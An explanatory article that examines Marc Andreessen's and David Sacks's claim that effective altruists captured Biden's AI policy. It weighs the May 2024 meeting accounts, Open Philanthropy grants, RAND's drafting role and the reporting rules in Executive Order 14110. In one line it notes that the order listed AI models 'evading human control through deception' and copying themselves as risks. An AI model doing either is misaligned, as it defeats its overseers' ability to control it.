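# Marc Andreessen's claim that effective altruists captured Biden's AI policy, and the replies

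## What did Andreessen say about Biden's AI policy?

Marc Andreessen is an American investor who co-created Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape. Since 2009 he has run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. In late 2024 and early 2025 he told several interviewers that officials in Joe Biden's administration had described to him a plan to put artificial intelligence under tight government control, with two or three large companies in the field and no start-ups. His political allies said that people who fear AI will cause a catastrophe, many of them effective altruists, were behind Biden's policy.

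Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Part of the movement now prioritizes preventing catastrophe from AI, and many adherents work at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Opponents call such people "doomers", a hostile label for anyone who thinks advanced AI may cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. By September 2026, the Department of War was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on official accounts.

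The allies' charge amounts to capture, meaning that an outside group controls a public policy so that it serves the group's aims instead of the public's. That is a much stronger charge than influence, since many groups meet with officials, and some get a clause changed, without controlling the policy. The policy in question is mainly Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

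Andreessen has a stake in AI policy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*, from January 2025, he says his firm is investing behind large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "as aggressively as we can". A rule that kept start-ups out of AI would cost him a lot of money. He has also sat on Meta's board for years, as Mike Masnick pointed out in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), so he has interests in large tech companies too. According to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The same page discloses that he and his wife were small early investors in The Free Press, whose founder conducted one of the interviews. These interests don't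 show that he misreported a meeting, but they are a reason to look closely at his wording.

### His argument before the meetings

Well before he gave his account of the White House, Andreessen set out a theory of AI regulation in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers" model and illustrated it with Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was ruining people, and bootleggers supported it because it increased sales of illegal liquor. The two groups never had to meet, and the politicians who sided with them could make the moral case while the bootleggers profited.

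Andreessen argued that the Baptists in the AI debate are people who truly believe AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and from open-source software, which anyone may download and alter. He expected the bootleggers to win a government-approved cartel and the Baptists to wonder where their reform had gone wrong.

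The essay's account is very different from the later charge against effective altruists. In the essay, companies capture the policy, and the sincere believers are rather pitiable figures who give them cover. The later charge reverses these roles, and evidence for one account isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Andreessen still had something good to say about Biden's policy after the October 2023 order. On 30 January 2024, three months after Biden signed it, he discussed the order's best and worst parts with the economist Tyler Cowen in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*.

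### What he says officials told him in May 2024

Andreessen says the break came on a trip to Washington with Horowitz in May 2024. The two have since described their dealings with the administration several times, and their accounts, given here in order, are not identical.

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz recorded a podcast to explain why they were backing Trump, whom they had met for dinner ten days before. Horowitz listed the Biden officials they had met: Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. They had tried to see Biden and failed. In the passages that Techdirt reprints, Horowitz complained that people in the inner White House thought they knew things nobody could know, for instance that start-ups would not matter and "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". He also compared the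 White House's approach to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that nobody could control.

By November, Andreessen was using harsher language. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that meetings "this spring" were the most alarming he had been in. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that officials laid out plans for "full government control" and advised him not to bother with start-ups, because "there's no way we're going to permit that to happen".

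In December Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss, on her podcast "Honestly", that AI start-ups were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, has the fullest quotation. Andreessen said officials expected "two or three big companies working closely with the government". The government would wrap them in a "government cocoon", shield them from competition and dictate what they did. He also told Weiss that he had objected that nobody can restrict mathematics that is already public. He said the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics underneath AI.

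People usually cite two interviews from January 2025, which differ a good deal in content. The relevant remarks in the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript are short. At 03:25:08, Andreessen says the administration had "declared intent" to put AI under the same kind of censorship and control as social media and the banks. At 03:32:50, he discusses the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI. He praises Yann LeCun and says the other two (he means Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio) hold far-left views that feed their "doomerism" and are lobbying for ruinous regulation. Hinton and Bengio are academics with long careers in the field, and lobbying for a law falls short of controlling a White House. Neither of Andreessen's remarks mentions effective altruists or the October 2023 order.

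Andreessen gave a more detailed account in his other interview, with Ross Douthat. The New York Times' *How Democrats Drove Silicon Valley Into Trump's Arms* (2025) first went out on the podcast "Matter of Opinion" on 17 January 2025. The paper released it again on 6 April under the title of Douthat's new show, "Interesting Times", so writers who give the April date are citing the same conversation. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reprints the passage on the meetings at length. In it, Andreessen says that "very senior people in the White House" described a national agenda for that term and the next, in which AI would belong to two or three large companies under direct government control. He says they told him "There will be no start-ups" and that, for people writing code and releasing it on the internet, "those days are over".

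### Three claims in one story

People who repeat the story tend to treat three claims as one: that officials wanted AI confined to a few controlled companies, that they threatened to classify areas of mathematics, and that effective altruists were behind it all. Each could be true without the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

The claim about a few companies is the most consistent. It appears from July 2024 onwards, and both Horowitz and Andreessen, who are business partners, report it. In the July passage, Horowitz reports a forecast that only a few companies *will be able to* build the largest models. From November, Andreessen reports that nobody else will be *allowed* to. The forecast was an ordinary opinion in 2024, and fairly close to Andreessen's own view of the economics. He told Fridman that only the giant cloud companies and foreign governments' investment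 funds could take the funding for such a model into the billions of dollars, though he also counted at least six first-rate teams. An official who said that the frontier would belong to a handful of rich firms, and that the government meant to watch those firms closely, could have left a start-up investor with the impression that Andreessen describes. The officials may also have been as blunt as he says, and Horowitz may have understated it in July. But Horowitz had little reason to understate it, since he was explaining why he had chosen Trump, and his car comparison shows little effort to be fair to the White House.

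In the Douthat version of the conversation, Andreessen and Horowitz had just asked how anyone could control open-source AI, since it is only mathematics and code. The official cited the precedent from physics and then said: "If we need to do that for math or A.I. going forward". So even in Andreessen's telling, the official was giving a conditional answer to a challenge, not announcing a programme. The precedent is partly real. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons and fissile material counts as secret from the moment somebody produces it, although most nuclear physics carried on in the open. An investor might reasonably be alarmed to hear a senior official use that example, but the remark is not enough to show that the Biden administration planned to classify mathematics.

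Andreessen's account of the meetings offers almost no support for the claim that effective altruists captured Biden's AI policy. In the passages from his interviews with Rogan, Weiss and Douthat, he blames the government. The motive he gives Douthat is political. He says officials wanted AI under careful control so that there would be "no hate speech or misinformation". This complaint about censorship follows on from his grievances over cryptocurrency and banking. He does not attribute the policy to fear of human extinction, the motive that would connect it to effective altruism.

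David Sacks, another technology investor, who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made that connection. The most explicit statement of the charge is his, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* of 31 May 2025. He granted that some worries about AI are legitimate, then described a network of groups with the same message and the same source of money, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to a co-founder of Anthropic who is the sister of that company's chief executive. The network's goal, according to Sacks, was "global AI governance", including control over who may buy computing power. "That sounds a lot to me like what the Biden administration was pursuing", he said, citing the October 2023 order, a rule licensing the sale of AI chips around the world,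 the AI Safety Institute, and a series of international summits. He also noted that powerful Biden staffers now worked at Anthropic. Later in the episode the hosts added the two-or-three-companies story, and after that the three claims were hard to separate.

Sacks points to similar policy positions and to the jobs Biden staffers later took, but neither shows that effective altruists captured Biden's AI policy. Plenty of people in Washington wanted the same chip controls for a different reason, which was China. The jobs staffers took after January 2025 may show where their sympathies lay, but not who was directing them in 2023. Still, Sacks named policies, donors and employers, so his version is much easier to test than an account of a private conversation. People often cite this argument together with his November 2025 post about a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but that post was about public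 opinion, not what Biden's officials did. In it, he argued that effective altruist donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025).

On 1 March 2026, two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Sacks reposted the December 2024 video of Andreessen talking to Weiss. He wrote "True", and added that the Biden AI staffers had gone to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America, which also described Anthropic's recruits as the officials behind the agenda that Andreessen had heard about. Sacks did not claim in his post that any of them had met with Andreessen. The renewed attention brought no new witness or document to support Andreessen's account. Andreessen has meanwhile joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the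 introduction to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast episode from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### How far anyone can check the account

Andreessen and Horowitz almost certainly met senior people. Within weeks, Horowitz publicly named three of them, Raimondo, Zients and Sullivan, any of whom could have contradicted him. He gave no dates, but it is natural to infer that he meant the May meetings. Raimondo ran the Commerce Department and did not work in the White House, so Zients and Sullivan best fit the "inner core" that Andreessen described to Douthat. In these accounts, Andreessen does not attribute any statement to a named person. The quotations he gives also change between interviews, as one would expect when someone recalls a conversation after six or eight months, so they are best treated as paraphrase.

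Masnick argues in Techdirt that the two investors were annoyed about access, not policy. Biden would not see them, and Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had ignored at least half a dozen requests, while Trump had a three-hour dinner with them. Masnick is probably partly right, but his explanation covers the investors' mood, not what Zients or Sullivan said. The two also met the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the commerce secretary, which is ample access by any normal standard.

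The most useful contradiction comes from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who disputed Andreessen's description as a guest on Weiss's podcast. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* covers his complaints about the administration in the same interview, so he was not covering for Biden. OpenAI would have been an obvious choice for any plan to protect two or three companies, so if officials were serious about one, Altman is one of the few people outside government who ought to have heard of it. He would also have had good reason to keep quiet about an offer of protection from his competitors. His account is some evidence that officials had not already put a settled plan to the companies, but it is much weaker evidence that no official said something sweeping in a single meeting with two investors.

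No recording or minutes of the May meetings are public. Visitor logs could confirm who came and on which day, but not what anyone said. The Presidential Records Act closes Biden's White House papers to public requests until January 2030, five years after he left office. That rule does not cover Commerce Department papers, so any notes Raimondo or her staff took could become public sooner. Without such records, nobody outside the room can establish whether an official said that start-ups would not be permitted or only that they would not matter, which is what the dispute over the meetings is about. Even a complete transcript would not settle the charge against effective altruists, since it would record what the officials wanted and not who had persuaded them.

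## How much influence did people linked to effective altruism have?

People linked to effective altruism had a good deal of influence on Biden's AI policy, mostly on its rules for the most powerful models and for advanced chips. They ran think tanks that advised the White House, and some had worked there. Researchers at one of the think tanks reportedly supplied draft text for the October 2023 executive order. Much of the evidence comes from grant databases, government documents and on-the-record statements, so it is firmer than Andreessen's account of the May 2024 meetings, but it does not show that effective altruists captured the policy.

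### Grants to think tanks

In October 2023, shortly before Biden signed the order, Politico published an investigation by Brendan Bordelon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon traced funding from Open Philanthropy to several think tanks that advise the government on AI. The most dependent was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received nearly all of its funding from Open Philanthropy, with $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later worked in the Biden White House and in July 2022 became head of RAND, a research organization that has advised the US government since the 1940s.

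Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, which together account for the usual figure of "more than $15 million". Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October, bringing the 2023 total to at least $26 million. Matheny could spend all of this money as he chose. The October gift came too late to have paid for much advice on the order Biden signed on 30 October, and Matheny put it into a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

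RAND told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its findings. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation also funds people in AI policy who don't share its worries about catastrophe. These replies mostly answer the charge that the money changed what researchers concluded. But a foundation can gain influence without changing anyone's conclusions, by paying for more people who already think advanced AI is dangerous to work on it full time in Washington. Those people then have papers ready when officials need advice at short notice.

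### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

Open Philanthropy also helped to create the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays technology specialists to work temporarily in government. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. By October 2023, Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation for the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

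Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest, since fellows could help write rules in which their funder had a stake. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. However, in August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", though it added that it did not expect any particular worldview.

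Outside money for government staff is legal and fairly ordinary. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities and non-profits lend people to the government and keep paying them. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, found that Google and Microsoft were helping to pay AI staffers in Congress through a science non-profit. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into such appointments in 2024. He pointed out that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used the same law to place associates in the White House science office. Cruz's complaint about secrecy was fair, because agencies do not have to report these appointments to the government's personnel office (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*).

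However, Horizon's placements are weak evidence of influence on Biden's AI policy. The best-documented ones were in Congress, which did not write the October 2023 order and passed no general law on advanced AI while he was president. Horizon also did not favour his party. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

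### Matheny, Alstott and Buchanan

Matheny fits the charge better than anyone else. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quotes a speech he gave to effective altruists in 2017, when he worked at the intelligence agencies' research arm. He told them that government jobs were low-hanging fruit "that we should be picking as effective altruists", and that even fairly junior posts carried great influence. Critics treat the speech as a plan of infiltration, though any political movement gives its younger members roughly the same advice. Still, Matheny was openly urging effective altruists to join the government, and he later took senior posts there himself.

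From March 2021 to June 2022 he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Jeff Alstott, whom Politico also called a well-known effective altruist, worked with him in both places and joined RAND in 2022. So when Biden's staff drafted the order, both men were outside advisers with good contacts.

Ben Buchanan was still in the administration. Matheny had hired him from CSET, where he ran a project on AI and cybersecurity, and he later became Biden's special adviser on AI. On 17 April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* made public the details of his appointment, using records the paper had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the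 cost, which they do not for a Horizon fellowship.

The documents confirm a personal connection. The founder of a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy brought a colleague into the White House, and the colleague rose to a more senior position. Buchanan replied that he had broken no law or ethics rule, that he took orders only from Biden and his senior staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The Washington Examiner conceded that ties to CSET do not mean that its donors dictated anyone's opinions. It also noted that Anthropic supported the chip export controls Buchanan worked on, but the letter it cites dates from 2025, when the controls were already in place.

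Writers on this subject often call someone an effective altruist just because they worked somewhere that Open Philanthropy funds. The movement has no membership list, so the best evidence is usually what people say about themselves, and Matheny described his ties to it clearly enough in a 2017 speech. Buchanan's documented link is that he used to work for an organization with an effective altruist funder. That makes it more likely that he heard the movement's arguments, but it doesn't show that he accepted them.

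### Who wrote the reporting rules?

Section 4 of the October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, safety tests and security. In December 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that RAND had helped write the order. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, Cruz summarized findings that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked on Section 4 in particular.

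RAND has acknowledged taking part but disputed how much it did. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the next week. A spokesperson later described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. These statements could all be true if Matheny left the work to Alstott, though "technical expertise" understates drafting clauses of a presidential order. The drafts do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare them with what Biden signed.

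Cruz also claimed that the order adopted all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee. Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already advising on the text, he may have been recommending what he knew was in it. The rest of Cruz's letter calls for caution. He thought the order was a plan to censor speech and protect established companies, and he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, which gets the relationship backwards. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

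The voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023 are a likelier source than RAND for at least one part of the order. The order required developers to report how they protected their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who had just co-written a report on that subject, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that neither he nor his centre had known about the order, and that its provisions on weights were already in the commitments. He was defending his employer, but the commitments are public and do cover the security of weights. He also thought his centre's work might have influenced other parts of the order indirectly.

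The overlaps with Anthropic look worse than the drafting does. During 2023 Matheny sat on the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. RAND called Matheny "financially disinterested", and Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company. Even so, a think tank advising on rules for AI companies ought to avoid such ties. But it is hard to find a policy that Anthropic gained through them. In April 2023 Alstott was circulating a proposal for AI licences, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. Matheny also recommended licensing to Congress. In June, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

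### Other people who shaped the policy

RAND worked on part of a long order. Much of the rest dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI, and owed more to people who were irritated by talk of extinction. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a statement of principles on such harms. He told Politico that the effective altruists' focus on catastrophe was "speculative science fiction". Trade unions and civil-rights groups also pressed their own concerns. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, and the NAACP both lobbied on AI for the first time in 2023, according to an OpenSecrets analysis described in a news article that the forum user Espiritdescali reposted.

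The companies had the most direct access, since the White House negotiated the voluntary commitments with them. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also urged Congress to license advanced AI. This matched the safety advocates' position, and critics suspected he wanted protection from competitors. On this point, Andreessen's original "Baptists and bootleggers" theory is better than the later story about effective altruists, because it at least includes the companies.

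### Chip controls and the criticism from the left

Some of the earliest complaints about the network's power came from socialists. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued that Biden's October 2022 limits on chip exports gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET. CSET's current and former staff held senior White House posts and had long written in favour of using export rules to hold back Chinese AI. The article objected that the network had helped turn AI into an arms race and made relations with China more hostile.

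Jacobin and David Sacks disagree about nearly everything else, but both see this network behind the chip controls. They may well be right that its influence was greatest there. Matheny listed export controls first in his internal remark, and Buchanan was one of the main architects of the January 2025 rule on chip sales around the world. But the China hawks did not need effective altruism to want the controls, and one of them, Jake Sullivan, was in the White House. He said in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Jacobin's evidence shows that people from CSET were well placed and already held the relevant opinion. This is good evidence that they influenced the policy, but much weaker evidence that they directed it.

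### Where Biden's AI staff went

Sacks said in a March 2026 post that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic, which is broadly accurate for the best-known names. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, named Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra as hires and Buchanan as an adviser. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* gives more detail. Kelly had been a special assistant to the president at the National Economic Council and then the first director of the AI Safety Institute before she joined Anthropic in March 2025 as head of beneficial deployments. Chhabra had been coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, a title Matheny had once held.

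A fourth name shows how loosely people compile these lists. Albergotti listed Benjamin Merkel, an Anthropic legislative analyst, among staff who had worked for Republicans, while The Daily Beast described him as Biden's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. He may have done both, but his career is weak evidence for either side.

Anthropic was not the only AI company that hired Biden officials. By August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had counted 98 senior Biden staff who had gone to AI industry companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Sacks could fairly reply that most of the 98 had not run AI policy, while Kelly, Chhabra and Buchanan had. But Anthropic is in a fight with the White House, so it has an obvious reason to hire people from either party who know how the White House works. Cailian Press (财联社,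 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had appointed at least two former Trump officials that year, one of them to its board.

The hires probably reflect some shared outlook, since people who had spent years on AI risk would naturally like a company that talks about it constantly, but that outlook isn't necessarily effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a Trump adviser's memo, which circulated in the White House in September 2026, placed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at the foundation of the movement. Amodei says he is not a member, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, has said "I don't identify with that terminology". Her answer sounds rather lawyerly, given the company's early investors and her marriage to Open Philanthropy's former head. Her answer also doesn't show what Kelly or Chhabra believed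 when they worked for Biden.

### Was it capture?

For this to be capture, people linked to effective altruism must have supplied provisions that the White House was unlikely to adopt without them, and they must have got their way when other interests objected.

Judging by Politico's reporting and RAND's own statements, RAND very probably supplied text for Section 4. This is the best-supported part of the charge, and anyone who dismisses the whole story as a conspiracy theory is wrong about this part.

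It is much less likely that the reporting rules existed only because of RAND. By July 2023 the leading companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities and share information about risks. Making such reporting mandatory is an obvious next step for any administration that wants to look serious. Without RAND, the rules might have been vaguer or covered different models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes companies in 2026 submitting models for government review before release, in conditions "awfully similar" to those under Biden. An administration openly hostile to effective altruism had adopted this approach by itself. Models were far more capable by then, so this doesn't prove that Biden's staff would have done the same in 2023, but it does show that officials can arrive at such rules without the movement's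 help.

The network's record when others objected was mixed. It did well on chip controls, where the national security establishment sided with it against the chipmakers. It also did well on at least one appointment, that of Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Christiano, a researcher, had put the chance of doom at 50% once AI reaches human level, and the Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presented his selection as a sign of infiltration. But the institute had no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

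Matheny and Alstott did not get licensing, the most ambitious thing they asked for, even though they had contacts, money and a detailed proposal, and Altman publicly supported the idea. The October 2023 order required reports rather than licences, and Congress passed no licensing law. Alstott had also wanted to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, but in July 2024 Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being. Andreessen and other investors in open-source AI had wanted that outcome.

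## What did Biden's AI policy require, and was it moderate?

The October 2023 order made moderate demands of AI companies. Developers of the largest models had to report to the government, but the order gave the government no power to stop them from training or releasing a model. Biden's export controls were much tougher, and a rule issued in his last week in office extended them to the weights of some AI models. David Sacks listed the order and the export rule as parts of one programme, but they should be judged separately.

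### How the reporting rule worked

Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act is best known for letting the government require factories to fill its orders first, but it also lets the government demand information from companies in industries that matter to national defence. In section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden told the commerce secretary to use the act to collect reports from developers of powerful models and owners of very large computing clusters.

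Developers had to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were building or planned to build. The order defines this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company had to disclose its training plans, its defences against theft and sabotage, who held the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Until the government's standards agency published guidance on testing, companies had to report only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

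Developers can't reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. The rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of a computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power if it was in a single data centre, had fast internal networking and had a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second.

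A cluster of that speed reaches 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, at full theoretical speed. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, so about a month is more realistic. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip in 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the cluster would need about 100,000 of them. Renting H100s at $2 an hour each, which was cheap for the time, a developer would have spent about $140 million to reach the threshold, more than all but a very few start-ups could spend on one model.

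The same arithmetic puts the cost of reaching the biological threshold at only about $140,000, which a small company or a university could afford. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, passed that threshold roughly tenfold in 2024 with its protein model ESM3. This was the part of the rule most likely to burden start-ups, but Andreessen's and Horowitz's best-known complaints are about the giant general-purpose models.

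The order did not impose licensing, a pause or approval before release. A company that had filed its reports could publish its model without waiting for a reply, even if the safety tests had gone badly. The day after Biden signed the order, the computer scientists Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani confirmed in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* that it did not include licensing or liability for developers. They oppose licensing, so they had good reason to look for it. The order never mentions existential risk, as they also pointed out, but its passages on evading human control and on models that copy themselves express much the same fear.

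In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the act to compel reports. That September the department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending mandatory reporting after about a year.

### The rest of the order

The reporting rule takes up about one of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counted 150 requirements in the order, all of them tasks for federal bodies. Only 23, or 15%, dealt with safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Another 21 were about recruiting and keeping AI specialists in government. Others covered discrimination, consumer protection, privacy, workers' rights, the government's own use of AI, and easier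 immigration for people with AI skills.

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, likewise classifies the order as one that "primarily applies to the government, rather than the private sector". CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, runs the database, so a sceptic may prefer Stanford's count. The Stanford researchers are not neutral either, since they called the order "worth celebrating", but anyone can check their list against the order's text.

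Counting requirements gives a hiring memo the same weight as a reporting rule for every leading AI company. The deadlines give a better idea of what the White House thought urgent. In the safety section, 90% of the requirements had deadlines, compared with half of those on workers and privacy. Stanford HAI had found that agencies carried out tasks in earlier AI orders considerably more often when the tasks had deadlines. The order's breadth is good evidence that people worried about catastrophe did not control the whole document, but it is little evidence of who controlled the section they cared about most.

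### Andreessen's and Horowitz's objections

Days after Biden issued the order, Andreessen and Horowitz signed an open letter to him that criticised its definition of dual-use models and warned of harm to open-source AI. Andreessen was less critical in January 2024, when he told Tyler Cowen that the order was "quite benign in terms of its just flat-out directives", according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript. He added that people had discussed much worse ideas while the White House was preparing it, which, if true, means that some people argued for harsher measures that the order left out.

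He complained to Cowen that the order "green-lit" about 15 regulatory agencies to take charge of AI "in undefined ways". The complaint has some basis. Stanford's researchers counted more than 50 federal bodies responsible for leading at least one task, and although most of the tasks were studies, guidelines and plans, some could lead to regulation. Section 4.3 required officials to take steps to make AI security guidelines compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. But an executive order cannot give an agency powers that Congress has withheld, so the agencies would have had to apply existing law to particular uses of AI. Andreessen recommended nearly the same thing later in the conversation, when he said the government should leave the technology alone and regulate its uses under existing rules.

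Horowitz was harsher, saying on a visit to Washington soon afterwards that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024)). On open models, though, the order only required the Commerce Department to consult the public and make recommendations. Horowitz could reasonably fear what the department would recommend, but it had not yet made any recommendations.

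He also argued that the government could not enforce a threshold based on computing power. Officials would have depended on companies to report honestly, though they could have checked those reports against the separate reports on clusters. Narayanan and colleagues made the argument better, pointing out that someone can cheaply change a released model's behaviour with a little extra training, using far less computing power than any threshold. Either way, a rule that is hard to enforce is a poor tool for capture. This rule also required reports from OpenAI, Google and their closest rivals, and from almost no one else.

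In the July 2024 podcast that explained their support for Trump, the two investors described the order as regulating who could operate supercomputers, Fortune reported, and Andreessen said the administration would create "an OPEC of AI". The order required cluster owners to identify themselves but did not limit who could own a cluster. It also told agencies to promote competition, stop unlawful collusion, and deal with dominant firms that used their control of chips and computing power against competitors. Biden repeated the aim of keeping the field open to small developers in a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure (Federal Register (2025)). Such statements are easy to make, but a government trying to build a cartel would have little reason to tell its own competition authorities to look for collusion.

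The podcast's list of topics includes a "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI" (The Ben & Marc Show (2024)). Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours stronger safety rules, replied in *AI 73 Openly Evil AI* (2024) that the order limited nothing and only required companies to announce what they were doing. He passes over the plan to make infrastructure guidelines compulsory, but he is right that the order did not limit math operations. Developers had to report once they reached 10²⁶ operations, and could then exceed that number by any amount.

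In the podcast, Andreessen also told his story about classifying mathematics. He called his quotation of the official "verbatim", but it is blunter than the version he gave Ross Douthat six months later. The order contains no provision for classifying mathematics.

### The best case against the order

There is still a respectable argument, based only on the order's text, that it was not moderate. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep the country supplied in wartime, and Biden used it to require continuous reporting from a civilian industry, much of which had no defence contracts. He also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents normally use for sanctions, relying on an emergency that Barack Obama had declared over cyberattacks in 2015. Under that act, the Commerce Department was to write rules making American cloud companies report any foreigner who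 trained a very large model on their machines. People who dislike government by emergency powers had good reason to object, even if the duties were light.

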